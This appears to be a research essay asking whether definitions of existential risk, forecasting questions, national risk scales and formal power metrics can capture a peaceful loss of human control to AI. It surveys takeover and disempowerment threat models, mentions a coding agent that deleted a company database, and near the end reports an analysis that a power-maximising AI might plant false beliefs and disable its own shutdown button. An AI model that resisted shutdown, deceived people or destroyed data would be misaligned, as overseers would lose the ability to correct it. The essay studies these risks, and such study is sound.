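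The definitions can include surviving without control, but they don't classify outcomes by whether people have control. Under the 2002 classes, a democratic world that stayed at today's level of technology forever would be a crunch, even if its citizens chose this and controlled their society in every other way. A world in which people decided nothing might avoid all four classes, provided machines produced enough of what is valuable.

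Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that the popular definitions of existential risk are techno-utopian. This matters here because a definition that measures the future against one group's idea of success is poorly suited to protecting everyone else's right to choose.

A pleasant world can also count as a catastrophe if it rules out a far better one. If the hypothetical country covered the whole planet, it might qualify because its people, though they live well, can no longer pursue anything their systems don't already provide. Whether that loss is drastic depends on how good the alternatives were, and reasonable people could disagree about that even if they agreed on all the facts about the country.

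### Slow routes to catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system turning on humanity. The paper quotes Ord's claim that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a modest shock causes it to collapse permanently.

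Kasirzadeh traces the accumulative route using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect each other. A small disturbance spreads through connected systems, feedback makes it larger, and beyond some threshold the whole network changes abruptly. In her 2040 scenario, personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into homes through smart devices, and surveillance has made people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Together these problems leave civilisation fragile, though none would end it alone.

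Kasirzadeh answers the objection that slow harms can't be existential. Her account doesn't cover the hypothetical country, because her slow route, like the fast one, ends in irreversible collapse. The country is stable, and its AI systems may well make it better at handling shocks. She also leaves the question of where the critical thresholds lie to other work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) treat a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in itself.

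### Three ways to lose power

"Disempowerment" is as ambiguous as "control". Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three meanings:

- Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Power isn't always illegitimate. A basketball coach directs the players, but with their consent and for their benefit.
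- Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build a good life for themselves, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form social connections.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Of the three, incapacitation is the most likely to show up in ordinary statistics, since people who can't obtain food or shelter die earlier and earn less. Disenfranchisement could leave every figure for health and income unchanged. In the hypothetical country, for example, citizens aren't incapacitated and may have better lives than before, but they have lost nearly all their influence over where their society is going.

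Bales's argument covers less than his terms suggest. He examines only takeovers in which AI systems actively seize power, and sets aside two other routes that he considers worth studying: a group of people using AI to seize power, and the world becoming too complex for humans to understand and shape. He also defines disenfranchisement for humanity as a species. By his definition, humanity hasn't been disenfranchised if a single dictator directs everything, because one human still influences civilisation, even if no one else does.

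He concludes that AI could disempower people in several ways, but that the most radical forms would require extremely powerful AI. For example, systems that rule people for their labour would have to be strong enough to take control, yet weak enough that human workers are still useful to them. That range of capability may be narrow or nonexistent. This does not make societal loss of control less likely where institutions hand over their decisions voluntarily, because the systems then don't have to seize control.

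### From definitions to numbers

Researchers who study global catastrophic risk, a wider category that includes disasters humanity could recover from, gave figures early on. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited a book on the subject in 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Future of Humanity Institute's web page about it, says that a disaster causing 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not count as a global catastrophe, but one causing 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would. The page gives no exact threshold between these figures.

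Both pairs of figures value a death at $1 million, far below the roughly $13.5 million that American agencies use. This scale cannot measure a disaster that kills no one and costs no money, although Bostrom's definition of existential risk can include one.

American law defines existential risk even more narrowly. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, which incorporates a 2022 act on global catastrophic risk, defines it as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This excludes permanent dictatorship and permanent collapse. The definition of global catastrophic risk is much looser and covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". A worldwide loss of control might fit it. So under federal law, a permanent loss of control that humanity survived could at most be a global catastrophic risk, the category philosophers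 use for disasters humanity might recover from.

Some definitions are wider. In a brief on assessing these risks, the research organisation RAND lists societal instability and reduced human capability as consequences, alongside deaths and damage to ecosystems. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) adopts a definition of catastrophe that gives two examples: several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Chin also lists gradual loss of control as a separate risk and includes lost autonomy among the harms. Neither RAND's list nor Chin's definition sets a threshold for severe disruption, and a loss of control that causes no disruption could still fall outside both.

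### What forecasters could settle

Forecasters need more precise definitions than philosophers do, because someone has to check later whether a prediction came true. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, ran a tournament on existential risk with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explained that the institute divided existential catastrophe into two categories. Catastrophe meant that at least 10 percent of humanity (about 800 million people today) died within five years, and extinction meant that the population fell below 5,000. An AI takeover that left everyone alive would count as neither, although the tournament had "existential risk" in its name.

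*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent and the chance of extinction at 6 percent. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. For AI alone, Hadshar, who wrote up those results with the institute, reports medians of 12 percent for catastrophe and 3 percent for extinction among experts, and about 2 percent and 0.4 percent among superforecasters. Such figures leave out every scenario in which humanity survives without control, though people often cite them as estimates of existential risk from AI.

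The institute tried to do better in 2023 by bringing together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics to work out why they disagreed. Josh Rosenberg, one of the researchers, later explained in a forum comment that the researchers had wanted to stay close to Ord's definition. But after several rounds with experts, they still couldn't find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had come about, and had even more trouble with the "destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

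They settled on a definition that covers extinction and unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, starting before 2100, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years. The world economy was worth about $100 trillion in 2022, so it would have to shrink by 99 percent to meet the economic threshold. The definition covers two of Ord's three categories but leaves out dystopia, the one that includes life without control. One commenter thought it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes expected from an AI takeover, and saw no reason why the economy would collapse. That seems right, since AI systems that had taken over would presumably keep factories and power stations running.

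Critics of the definition had trouble finding a better one. In the same exchange, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, suggested also asking whether the AI systems in charge were meant to be humanity's successors and, if so, whether they were importantly misaligned. This would distinguish a takeover from a planned handover, but it brings back the value judgement, because whoever judges the forecast would have to decide which misalignments are important.

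Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* includes a question about the next thousand years that also counted very low self-reported wellbeing as a bad outcome. The worried group's median forecast was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent, compared with 20 percent and 0.12 percent for existential catastrophe by 2100. The two groups were much closer on the wider question, but it also covered a longer period, so the forecasts don't show how much of the change came from the wider definition.

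A wellbeing measure captures a miserable dystopia that keeps everyone alive, which a death count misses. But it can't detect a loss of control that people don't mind. The citizens of the hypothetical country might report being very satisfied, and Ord's category of dystopias that most inhabitants want wouldn't show up in the data.

### The survey that asks about disempowerment

Surveys of AI researchers have included the non-lethal outcome alongside extinction. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked one group how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent. A second group got the same question with human inability to control advanced AI systems specified as the cause, and the median answer was 10 percent.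 A third group, asked only about the next hundred years, gave a median answer of 5 percent.

The second result makes no sense if read literally, because catastrophes that come from an inability to control AI can't be more likely than all AI-caused catastrophes together. Random differences between the groups probably don't fully explain this, since a smaller survey in 2022 produced the same two medians. Mentioning loss of control seems to bring a vivid scenario to mind, which respondents then consider more likely.

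The wording also joins extinction and disempowerment with an "or". A researcher who answers 10 percent may be thinking only of extinction, only of permanent disempowerment, or of both. Subtracting the tournament's 3 percent for extinction doesn't give the share for disempowerment, because different people answered different questions. Researchers were therefore willing to give a probability for an outcome that includes surviving without control, but the survey doesn't show how likely they thought that part was. Because the question says "similarly", each respondent also has to decide which kinds of disempowerment are as severe as extinction.

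The table applies these definitions to a world in which every country has gone the way of the hypothetical one.

| Definition | What has to happen | Does this world count? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 and 2013 | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of potential | Yes, if a much better future was possible |
| Ord, unrecoverable dystopia | Civilisation survives with little or no value | Only if prosperity without collective choice has little value |
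| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | The loss of a large fraction of expected value | Yes, if the AI systems are likely enough to go wrong later |
| U.S. Code, existential risk | Human extinction | No |
| U.S. Code, global catastrophic risk | Significant harm or a setback to civilisation worldwide | Arguable |
| Tournament, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies within five years, or fewer than 5,000 people remain | No |
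| Institute's 2023 project, by 2100 | Extinction, or a collapse of the economy or population for a million years | No |
| Institute's 2023 project, thousand years | Very low wellbeing also counts | No, if people are content |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or disempowerment that is similarly permanent and severe | Depends on the respondent |

The definitions that clearly exclude a world where humanity survives without control are the ones people can apply without making a value judgement. Under the other definitions, whether that world counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the judgement of whoever applies them.

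### Is it a catastrophe if nobody suffers?

Forecasters could perhaps agree on better criteria if they agreed on why losing control is bad. Bales mostly sets this question aside, but remarks that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from a democracy losing it.

Some philosophers think that being under another's power is bad in itself. Philip Pettit argues that a person is dominated by anyone who could interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. Bales notes that Robert Sparrow has applied this idea to AI, arguing that even a benevolent superintelligence would be humanity's master. On this view, the hypothetical country suffers a serious loss on the day its voters can no longer reverse the arrangement, however well the systems behave afterwards.

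Others deny that power disempowers anyone while it goes unused. The argument also requires one party to hold power over another, and it isn't obvious that any party does in the hypothetical country. Its AI systems obey ministries and banks, and the ministries follow procedures that no election can change. A defender could reply that people are just as unfree under such an arrangement as under a person, but this goes beyond the original argument.

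Control can also be valuable as insurance. People who can still overrule their institutions can correct mistakes that nobody foresaw. Bales points out that many decisions today are made by people who care whether humanity survives, and that disenfranchisement would remove this safeguard. Under the expected-value definition, losing the ability to correct errors lowers the expected value of the future even before any error occurs. But this insurance is worth less when the risk of error is smaller, so if AI systems became more reliable than voters and politicians, the same reasoning would favour handing over more control to them.

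*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, draws that conclusion. It describes humans as selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and argues that aligned AI (AI that reliably pursues the goals people want it to) could do better in every respect. Handing over decisions might even increase people's effective control, because they would get more of what they want. Refusing to hand them over could then be "a grave mistake".

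*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that people must be able to change their goals later. Aligned AI could make people much better at achieving goals, and the citizens of the hypothetical country presumably wanted the higher incomes and safe streets they got. But they can't choose new goals for their society, so they have still lost control. If the systems changed course whenever voters asked, people would depend on AI about as much as a client depends on a good lawyer, which would be hard to call a catastrophe.

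Chin, Chiodo and colleagues also discuss Sven Nyholm, who questions whether control is always good. He argues that self-control usually is good but that control over others often isn't, as with slavery. A society's control over itself involves both, because a majority that decides for itself also decides for the minority. If the AI systems in the hypothetical country prevented voters from persecuting a minority, people would have lost some control, and many of them would think this an improvement. Democracies already limit majorities through constitutions, though most constitutions can be amended.

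The views conflict most sharply over an AI system that would govern well forever. People who value control only as insurance would lose nothing by handing over to it, while people who object to domination would still refuse. But nobody can currently show that an AI system will stay aligned for a decade, let alone for centuries. Until someone can, people who want insurance have nearly as much reason to oppose an irreversible handover as people who want self-government, and even enthusiasts for aligned AI have a reason to keep any handover reversible.

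## Can the scales governments use for national risks register a loss of control?

Governments score disasters as different as floods, pandemics and cyberattacks on a common scale to decide how much to prepare for each. Some governments' scales count damage to democratic institutions as well as deaths and costs. Loss of control could in principle be scored the same way. One attempt to do this measures harm only in dollars, so the hypothetical country, where incomes are rising, can't be plotted on its graph. The Dutch and Norwegian scales can give the country a score, but the score depends heavily on how analysts read the criteria, and both scales work best for sudden events.

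### Loss of control in dollars

In their Loss of Control Playbook of November 2025, Stix and colleagues sort scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. It doesn't cover how hard it is to undo the harm already done.

The researchers searched 130 works for passages that explained in detail how a loss of control would come about. They counted an outcome as loss of control if it met at least one of four definitions, including those in the EU Code and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 had an outcome concrete enough for the researchers to estimate its cost in money.

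Dollars stand in for both severity and persistence. Stix and colleagues argue that disasters usually cost more when they hurt more people or last longer, and they cite research on power cuts, pandemics, wars, hurricanes and bank crises. They convert each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The scale is logarithmic. A loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion, roughly the price put on human extinction, scores 100, so each tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points. A loss of $1.4 billion scores 62, and a loss of $200 billion scores about 77.

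The $1.4 billion figure is the lower boundary for loss of control. It comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011 to identify the incidents that most threatened the country. An earthquake or flood counted as a national-level event if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses, and a cyberattack on data counted at $1 billion. Stix and colleagues took the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation. Their upper boundary is existential catastrophe. They found no numerical definition of that in the literature, so they drew the line for illustration. The two boundaries separate three degrees:

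- A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as human extinction would be.

Of the 12 scenarios, eight are Bounded, four are Strict and none is a Deviation. The authors therefore infer that "loss of control" shouldn't cover anything as small as the AI incidents people had seen by then. The coding agent that wiped a company's database would be a Deviation.

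| Loss | Dollars | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Financial threshold in SB 53 | 1 billion | 61 |
| Lower boundary for loss of control | 1.4 billion | 62 |
| An AI email assistant makes people anxious, per year | 6.3 billion | 66 |
| OpenAI's "hundreds of billions", here 200 billion | 200 billion | 77 |
| Engineered pandemic as costly as Covid-19 | 14.4 trillion | 89 |
| Pandemic that kills 25 to 35 percent of humanity | 120 trillion | 96 |
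| Human extinction | 543.5 trillion | 100 |

The top of the scale depends on a very low dollar value for a life. The figure for extinction is the average of the world's total wealth and an estimate by the legal scholar Richard Posner that values each life at $50,000. At the $13.5 million per life that American agencies use, the deaths of 8 billion people would score about 116 on a scale that is supposed to end at 100. Applying the $50,000 value to smaller disasters would distort their scores too. A disaster that killed 20,000 people and damaged nothing would come to $1 billion, which would make it a Deviation.

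A more serious problem for non-lethal loss of control is that Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both axes, severity and persistence, so every scenario lies on a single diagonal line. If a model copied itself to servers around the world and nobody could remove it, but it did no damage, it would be extremely persistent and still score close to zero for persistence, because it would have cost almost nothing. Stix and colleagues think the two measures are nearly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted, and they list cases where the measures diverge as a subject for future research.

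### What happens to outcomes without a price

Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study, but some of the scenarios they used include it. One is by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which humans have disempowered but not wiped out. Dung also thinks that extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment by AI, so Stix and colleagues counted the harm in his scenario as extinction. They describe existential catastrophe as the point at which humanity completely loses control over its future, yet they counted the harm in all four scenarios in that category as if everyone had died.

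The email assistant in the table comes from a story by AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. In the story, the assistant slowly makes people anxious about writing to each other and quick to take offence, and years pass before everyone notices. Stix and colleagues assume that one percent of American adults, or 2.74 million people, develop an anxiety disorder, and that each costs $2,305 a year in extra medical care, for a total of about $6.3 billion. They call this estimate conservative, and it doesn't include the loss of trust between people.

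The filter probably excludes more cases like this. The researchers dropped 28 of the 40 scenarios because they couldn't price the outcome, and a political loss is harder to price than a blackout. So it is hard to tell how much the clustering on their graph reflects researchers' worries rather than which outcomes economists have already priced.

The hypothetical country doesn't appear on the graph, because its incomes are rising and the logarithm of a zero loss is undefined. The two alternatives that Stix and colleagues suggest would do no better. One scores the damage to each affected person's health between 0 and 1 and the other measures wellbeing, but the country's citizens may be healthy and content.

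One scenario in the playbook suggests a way to put a dollar figure on a loss of control, by estimating what people would pay to take control back. In this scenario, which comes from another story by Critch and Russell, humanity has come to depend on a "production web" of automated companies and has to decide whether to shut it down. Even in the best case, a shutdown leads to decades of economic dislocation. Stix and colleagues compare this with the Great Depression, when world output fell by about 15 percent, and estimate the cost at $16.7 trillion.

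Suppose the hypothetical country produces $1 trillion a year and would lose 15 percent of that by switching its systems off. The $150 billion loss would score 76, well inside the Bounded range. Measuring the loss from switching off seems better than counting damage in dollars, because the figure rises as the country becomes more dependent on the systems. But a country that never tries to switch them off never incurs the loss, so the figure remains an estimate. The researchers leave open how to quantify disempowerment that doesn't end in extinction.

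### The Dutch scale

The Netherlands scores political damage directly. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid (ANV), a network of research institutes and intelligence services, assesses national risks for the government. Under ANV's scoring guide, *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), analysts write a scenario and score its impact from A (limited) to E (catastrophic) on 18 criteria, including deaths and costs. The Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirmed in June 2026 that the risk analysis remains the government's framework across all ministries.

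Two of the criteria treat a loss of control as a harm in itself. The first covers territory that is unusable or no longer under the Dutch state's authority. If the state loses more than 1,000 square kilometres for half a year, the score is E before an adjustment for population density, even if nobody is hurt. The second covers unwanted access to important computer networks, which counts as a violation of the country's control over its digital space whatever the intruder then does. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would have scored on this criterion if the portal had belonged to the Dutch national government.

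Most writers on AI treat loss of control only as a possible cause of harm, but Dutch analysts already count losing control of land or networks as a harm in itself. Neither criterion would apply to a hypothetical country where the state still governs all its territory and the AI systems have permission to do everything they do.

The closest criterion is what the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, translates as "violation of the democratic constitutional system". Analysts consider five things: political representation, public administration, public order and security, the independent judiciary, and the rights and freedoms set down in law. For each, they decide whether its functioning is structurally hindered and whether the damage is limited or considerable.

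If at least half of the damaged items have considerable damage, the overall grade is considerable. (When all five are damaged, three is enough.) If none does, the grade is limited. Anything in between is medium. Analysts then read the class from a table:

| Overall grade | 1 or 2 items damaged | 3 or 4 items damaged | All 5 damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A | B | C |
| Medium | Not possible | C | D |
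| Considerable | C | D | E |

Two corrections can then change the score. It goes up one class if all the damage is limited but lasts more than half a year. It goes from D to E if exactly four items are damaged, all of them considerably.

ANV's criteria for social and political stability are meant to predict what an event might do to society. ANV concedes that, unlike its criteria for deaths and costs, they don't aim for measurable units. The guide still gives analysts enough rules to work through a case without any deaths, which the frameworks and laws on AI don't do.

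### The test case on the Dutch scale

An analyst who reads the Dutch criterion broadly could score the hypothetical country as follows:

1. Political representation: considerable. Parliament still meets, but its members can no longer change the budget or how the police work. Damage is considerable when it affects a large share of politicians, and this affects all of them.
2. Public administration: considerable. Services run well, but officials throughout the government no longer make the decisions they are responsible for.
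3. Public order and security: limited. AI systems direct the police, but the state keeps its monopoly on force and the streets are safe.
4. Independent judiciary: none, because AI systems have not taken over the courts.
5. Rights and freedoms: considerable. People can vote, but voting can't change how they are governed. ANV treats the loss of a right as considerable if elected representatives have approved it, or if parts of the state prevent people from using the right in practice.

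Damage is considerable in three of the four affected items, so the overall grade is considerable and the score is D. If the analyst also rated the damage to policing as considerable, the second correction would raise the score to E, the same class as a catastrophe.

A sceptical analyst could decide at the first step that the criterion doesn't apply, on the grounds that nothing hinders the institutions. Parliament handed the decisions over, and the ministries are doing what it asked. ANV's examples of how institutions come to harm are intimidation, bribery, violence, disinformation, covert influence and public distrust, and none of these has happened here. They are only examples, though, so they don't rule out a new cause.

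A third analyst might accept only the damage to parliament, and one item with considerable damage scores C. So the same country could score C, D or E, or get no score. The analysts would be disagreeing about whether a parliament that can't take its decisions back is still functioning. More data on the country wouldn't settle that, but ANV could settle it by adding an example to its guide.

The scale also takes little account of how long damage lasts. The half-year correction applies only when all the damage is limited, so in the hypothetical country it makes no difference whether voters lose control for seven months or permanently. For the natural environment, by contrast, ANV distinguishes between damage that lasts less than a year, one to ten years, and more than ten years.

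### The Norwegian scale

Norway's Directorate for Civil Protection (DSB) uses a simpler method, which it explains in DSB's *Risk Analysis at a Societal Level* (2019). Analysts score each scenario on ten types of consequence, one of which is the loss of democratic values and national capacity to govern. They rate four characteristics from 0 (not present) to 3 (present to a great extent):

- The event threatens the functioning of parliament and the government.
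- It threatens the functioning of other key institutions, such as the civil service, the courts, the financial sector and the media.
- People perceive it as an attack on key values such as equality and democracy.
- People perceive it as an attack on the individual's basic security and integrity.

The average determines the class. An average below 1 gets no score, and an average of 2.6 or higher gets an E. DSB usually brings together 20 to 40 experts in a seminar to judge the consequences of a scenario. They take part as specialists and don't formally represent their employers. DSB then collects more information if needed, sends the participants a draft and makes the final assessment itself.

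The experts might give the hypothetical country 3 points for each of the first three characteristics. They would give it 0 for the fourth, because people are safe and don't feel under attack. The average is 2.25, which is a D. The country can't get an E as long as its people feel safe, because an E requires 11 of the 12 points.

The word "perceive" could lower the score much further. If the citizens don't mind the arrangement, the third characteristic also gets 0. If the experts also decide that the other institutions are under only limited threat and give the second a 1, the average falls to 1, which is an A. So a population's acceptance of its loss of control lowers the country's score, even if nobody can reverse the loss.

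DSB converts the classes into points, doubling at each step from 1 for an A to 16 for an E, and adds up the points for all ten types. A D is worth 8 points, the same as an accident that kills between 101 and 300 people. The peaceful loss of a democracy therefore counts at most half as much as an accident that kills more than 300. If neither event scored on any other type, DSB would call the total consequences of that loss "very small", and those of a bloodless coup with an E for democratic values only "small".

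The country might also score points for social and psychological reactions, which DSB estimates from features of the event, such as whether it is unfamiliar and whether people can escape it. The highest possible score for these reactions would bring the country's total to 24 points, or "moderate". DSB warns against using its overall comparison of risks as a simple ranking. A minister who looked only at the total could easily overlook a serious political loss.

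Norway also has a consequence type for loss of territorial control, but DSB did not use it in its 2019 analyses because no scenario involved such a loss. DSB thinks the type must be revised before it is used, to reflect that foreign control of any Norwegian territory is unacceptable, however small the area or short the time. It also wants more thought given to threats that make the authorities submit to a foreign power without a conquest. That comes close to recognising that a state can lose control while its borders and buildings remain intact. But these threats still involve a foreign power, whereas the hypothetical country has given up control to systems that its own ministries bought.

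The figures that the Frontier Model Forum cites from Britain's National Risk Register cover only deaths and economic damage, so they would not capture a loss of control that caused neither.

### Slow change has no date

Someone has to select the hypothetical country as a scenario before anyone can score it, and the Norwegian rules make this difficult. An event must be possible in the near future, with everything it depends on already in place, and it must require extraordinary government action. DSB normally leaves future technology trends out of its likelihood estimates. A scenario description should normally include the season, the time of day and whether it is a working day, wherever these might matter. These rules make sense for a storm in the Oslo Fjord, which is one of the scenarios, but they are hard to apply to fifteen years of procurement decisions.

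DSB's *Analyses of Crisis Scenarios 2019* covers catastrophic events, including natural events, major accidents and intentional acts. Its 16 risk areas range from landslides to cyberattacks, and none concerns AI or the gradual weakening of institutions. The Norwegian government's *The threat landscape* does describe such weakening, in democracies where elected leaders change laws and practices step by step, often to remove judicial and parliamentary checks and keep the opposition from winning future elections. This is a serious political loss, but the description doesn't identify a main event that a seminar could score.

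The Dutch guide is more open to slow change. ANV counts "undermining" as damage to democratic institutions even if the effects appear only later, so an analyst could score the hypothetical country in its fifth year, before voters discover that they can't reverse anything. But for the social impact criterion, ANV asks analysts to look for "game changing" incidents that depart from the long-term trend, even though it acknowledges that societies mostly destabilise through long-term processes. If the loss of control is itself the trend, analysts would treat it as the baseline and measure incidents against it.

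A government can also have a suitable criterion and not apply it to AI. ANV's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2023) has a chapter on foreign subversion of the democratic system but none on AI. *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (December 2024), a Dutch analysis of AI and national security, treats dependence on large technology companies and on other countries that supply AI as an economic security issue. That classification affects the result, because the two economic criteria measure costs and damage to the economy's vitality. Dependence that makes the country richer might not score on either, but it could score D under the democratic criterion.

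Analysts could supply the missing event by choosing the day the loss becomes visible. Suppose the hypothetical country elects a party that promised to take back the budget, and on its first day in office the finance ministry explains that nobody there can draw up a budget without the AI systems. This scenario has a date, a place and a cause. A Dutch analyst would find it much harder to argue that parliament is functioning normally, so a C or higher seems likely. Norway's experts would have to wait, because DSB analyses only events that could happen under present conditions. By the time this one qualified, the ministry would already depend on the systems.

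## Can the control that people have be measured?

The experts who apply the Dutch and Norwegian scales must judge for themselves whether a parliament still works. A direct measure of how much control people have would let others check that judgement. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proposed several such measures, which give exact answers in a small simulated world with one person. Other researchers look for signs of lost control in the way AI models treat their users. For whole societies there are only rough indicators, all of which can change for reasons unrelated to control.

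### Influence in bits

Empowerment, the oldest of these measures, began as a general-purpose goal for robots and simulated animals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), noticed that players of the board game Othello do better when they keep many moves open, and that money and social status also give their owners more options. Counting options isn't enough, though, because several actions may lead to the same result and one action may have random results. They therefore measured how much the result of an action reveals about which action it was:

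empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the action, or a sequence of actions, and S is what the person perceives a fixed number of steps later. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, which is how much seeing the result reduces uncertainty about the action. The person picks each action with some probability p(a), and the formula uses the probabilities that make the mutual information as large as possible, so it measures the influence people could have, whatever they actually do.

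Suppose a person can give an AI system four orders, each with a different result, and gives each equally often. The result then shows which order they gave, and empowerment is log2(4) = 2 bits. If the system overrides the orders so that all four have the same result, the result shows nothing about the order, and empowerment is 0 bits. If the system obeys half the time and otherwise picks one of the four results at random, the intended result has a probability of 5/8 and each of the others 1/8. Empowerment is then about 0.45 bits, so the person has lost more than three quarters of their influence by this measure.

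Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that a person can perceive. A voter who affected a budget but never learned of its consequences would have no empowerment over it. That seems too strict for politics, but it captures one way of losing control, which is that government becomes too complex for anyone to follow.

The fixed number of steps is a more serious limitation. Suppose two systems both obey all four orders today, but one will stop obeying in a year. If the steps cover only the next month, both systems score 2 bits. Covering a longer period would separate them only if the analyst already knew how the second system would behave, and the analyst would then have little need for the measure.

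Empowerment also ignores what people want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct a case with a person who has one of four goals and three steps to reach it, and a robot that can set up the surroundings in two ways:

- The robot blocks all four goals but lets the person play with a board of seven switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
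- The robot freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none at all, which makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits.

A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the useless switches. A government could likewise score highly by consulting citizens on every street name but never on the budget.

### Counting the goals people can reach

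Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power by goals instead. The AI doesn't need to know what anybody actually wants, only what they might want. The calculation for one person has three steps:

1. For each possible goal, estimate the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, allowing for mistakes and limited knowledge.
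2. Square these probabilities and add them up. Squaring rewards reliability.
3. Take the logarithm to base 2, which gives the person's power in bits.

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 1 + 1 = 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, scores 4 × 1/4 = 1, or 0 bits. The metric also allows for mistakes, so power falls once a person has so many options that they often pick the wrong one, whereas empowerment never falls when a person gets more options.

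To combine people, Heitzig and Potham divide one by each person's total from the second step and add up the results. A lower sum is better. Two people with 1 bit each contribute 1/2 each, for a sum of 1. If one drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so no gain for the other can bring the sum back down to 1. Ten people with 3 bits each contribute 1.25 in total. If one rises to 20 bits and the other nine drop to 0, the sum rises to slightly more than 9. The metric therefore accounts for power concentration, which the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control leaves out.

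In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a newer version of the metric largely from axioms. It depends heavily on one parameter, ξ, which sets how strongly the metric protects a person's last bit of choice. If up to 2^ξ − 1 other people start with 1 bit each, no gains of theirs can outweigh the loss of that bit. With ξ = 1, this protects the bit against the gains of one other person, and protecting it against the gains of a million would take a ξ of about 20. The axioms require only that ξ be positive, so somebody has to make the political decision of how far a majority's gains may outweigh one person's loss.

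Both versions also add up people's power over future steps, so in principle a system that will stop obeying next year scores worse than one that won't. But the AI has to predict that change with its own model of the world. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, which would lead the AI to overestimate how much power people have.

The choice of goals matters just as much. Suppose the citizens of the hypothetical country want higher incomes, safe streets, good hospitals and punctual trains, and they get all four whatever they do. The 2026 formula counts each of these as a goal they can reach, so they have log2(4) = 2 bits of power. If the four goals are instead rival budgets, only one of which can pass, and the systems always pass the same one, the citizens have 0 bits. The 2025 paper leans towards lists of the second kind, where exactly one goal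 comes true. That seems right for measuring control, because otherwise people could score as powerful just for being well served.

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 metric in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated human, who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot had no information about the human's goal except that it could be to reach any open cell. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn helpful behaviour from the metric, but a test with one human in a grid provides very little evidence about how the metric would work in a society.

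Giving an AI this goal could also have side effects. According to Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the AI might give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them reach their goals. It would usually let people pause it, but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. The metric counts that help as part of people's own power, so the more they depend on the AI, the more power they would lose if it were removed. In the hypothetical country, an AI with this goal would have a reason to resist voters who wanted to get rid of it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even against people's power, which would give it a reason to reduce their dependence on it.

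### From one person to an electorate

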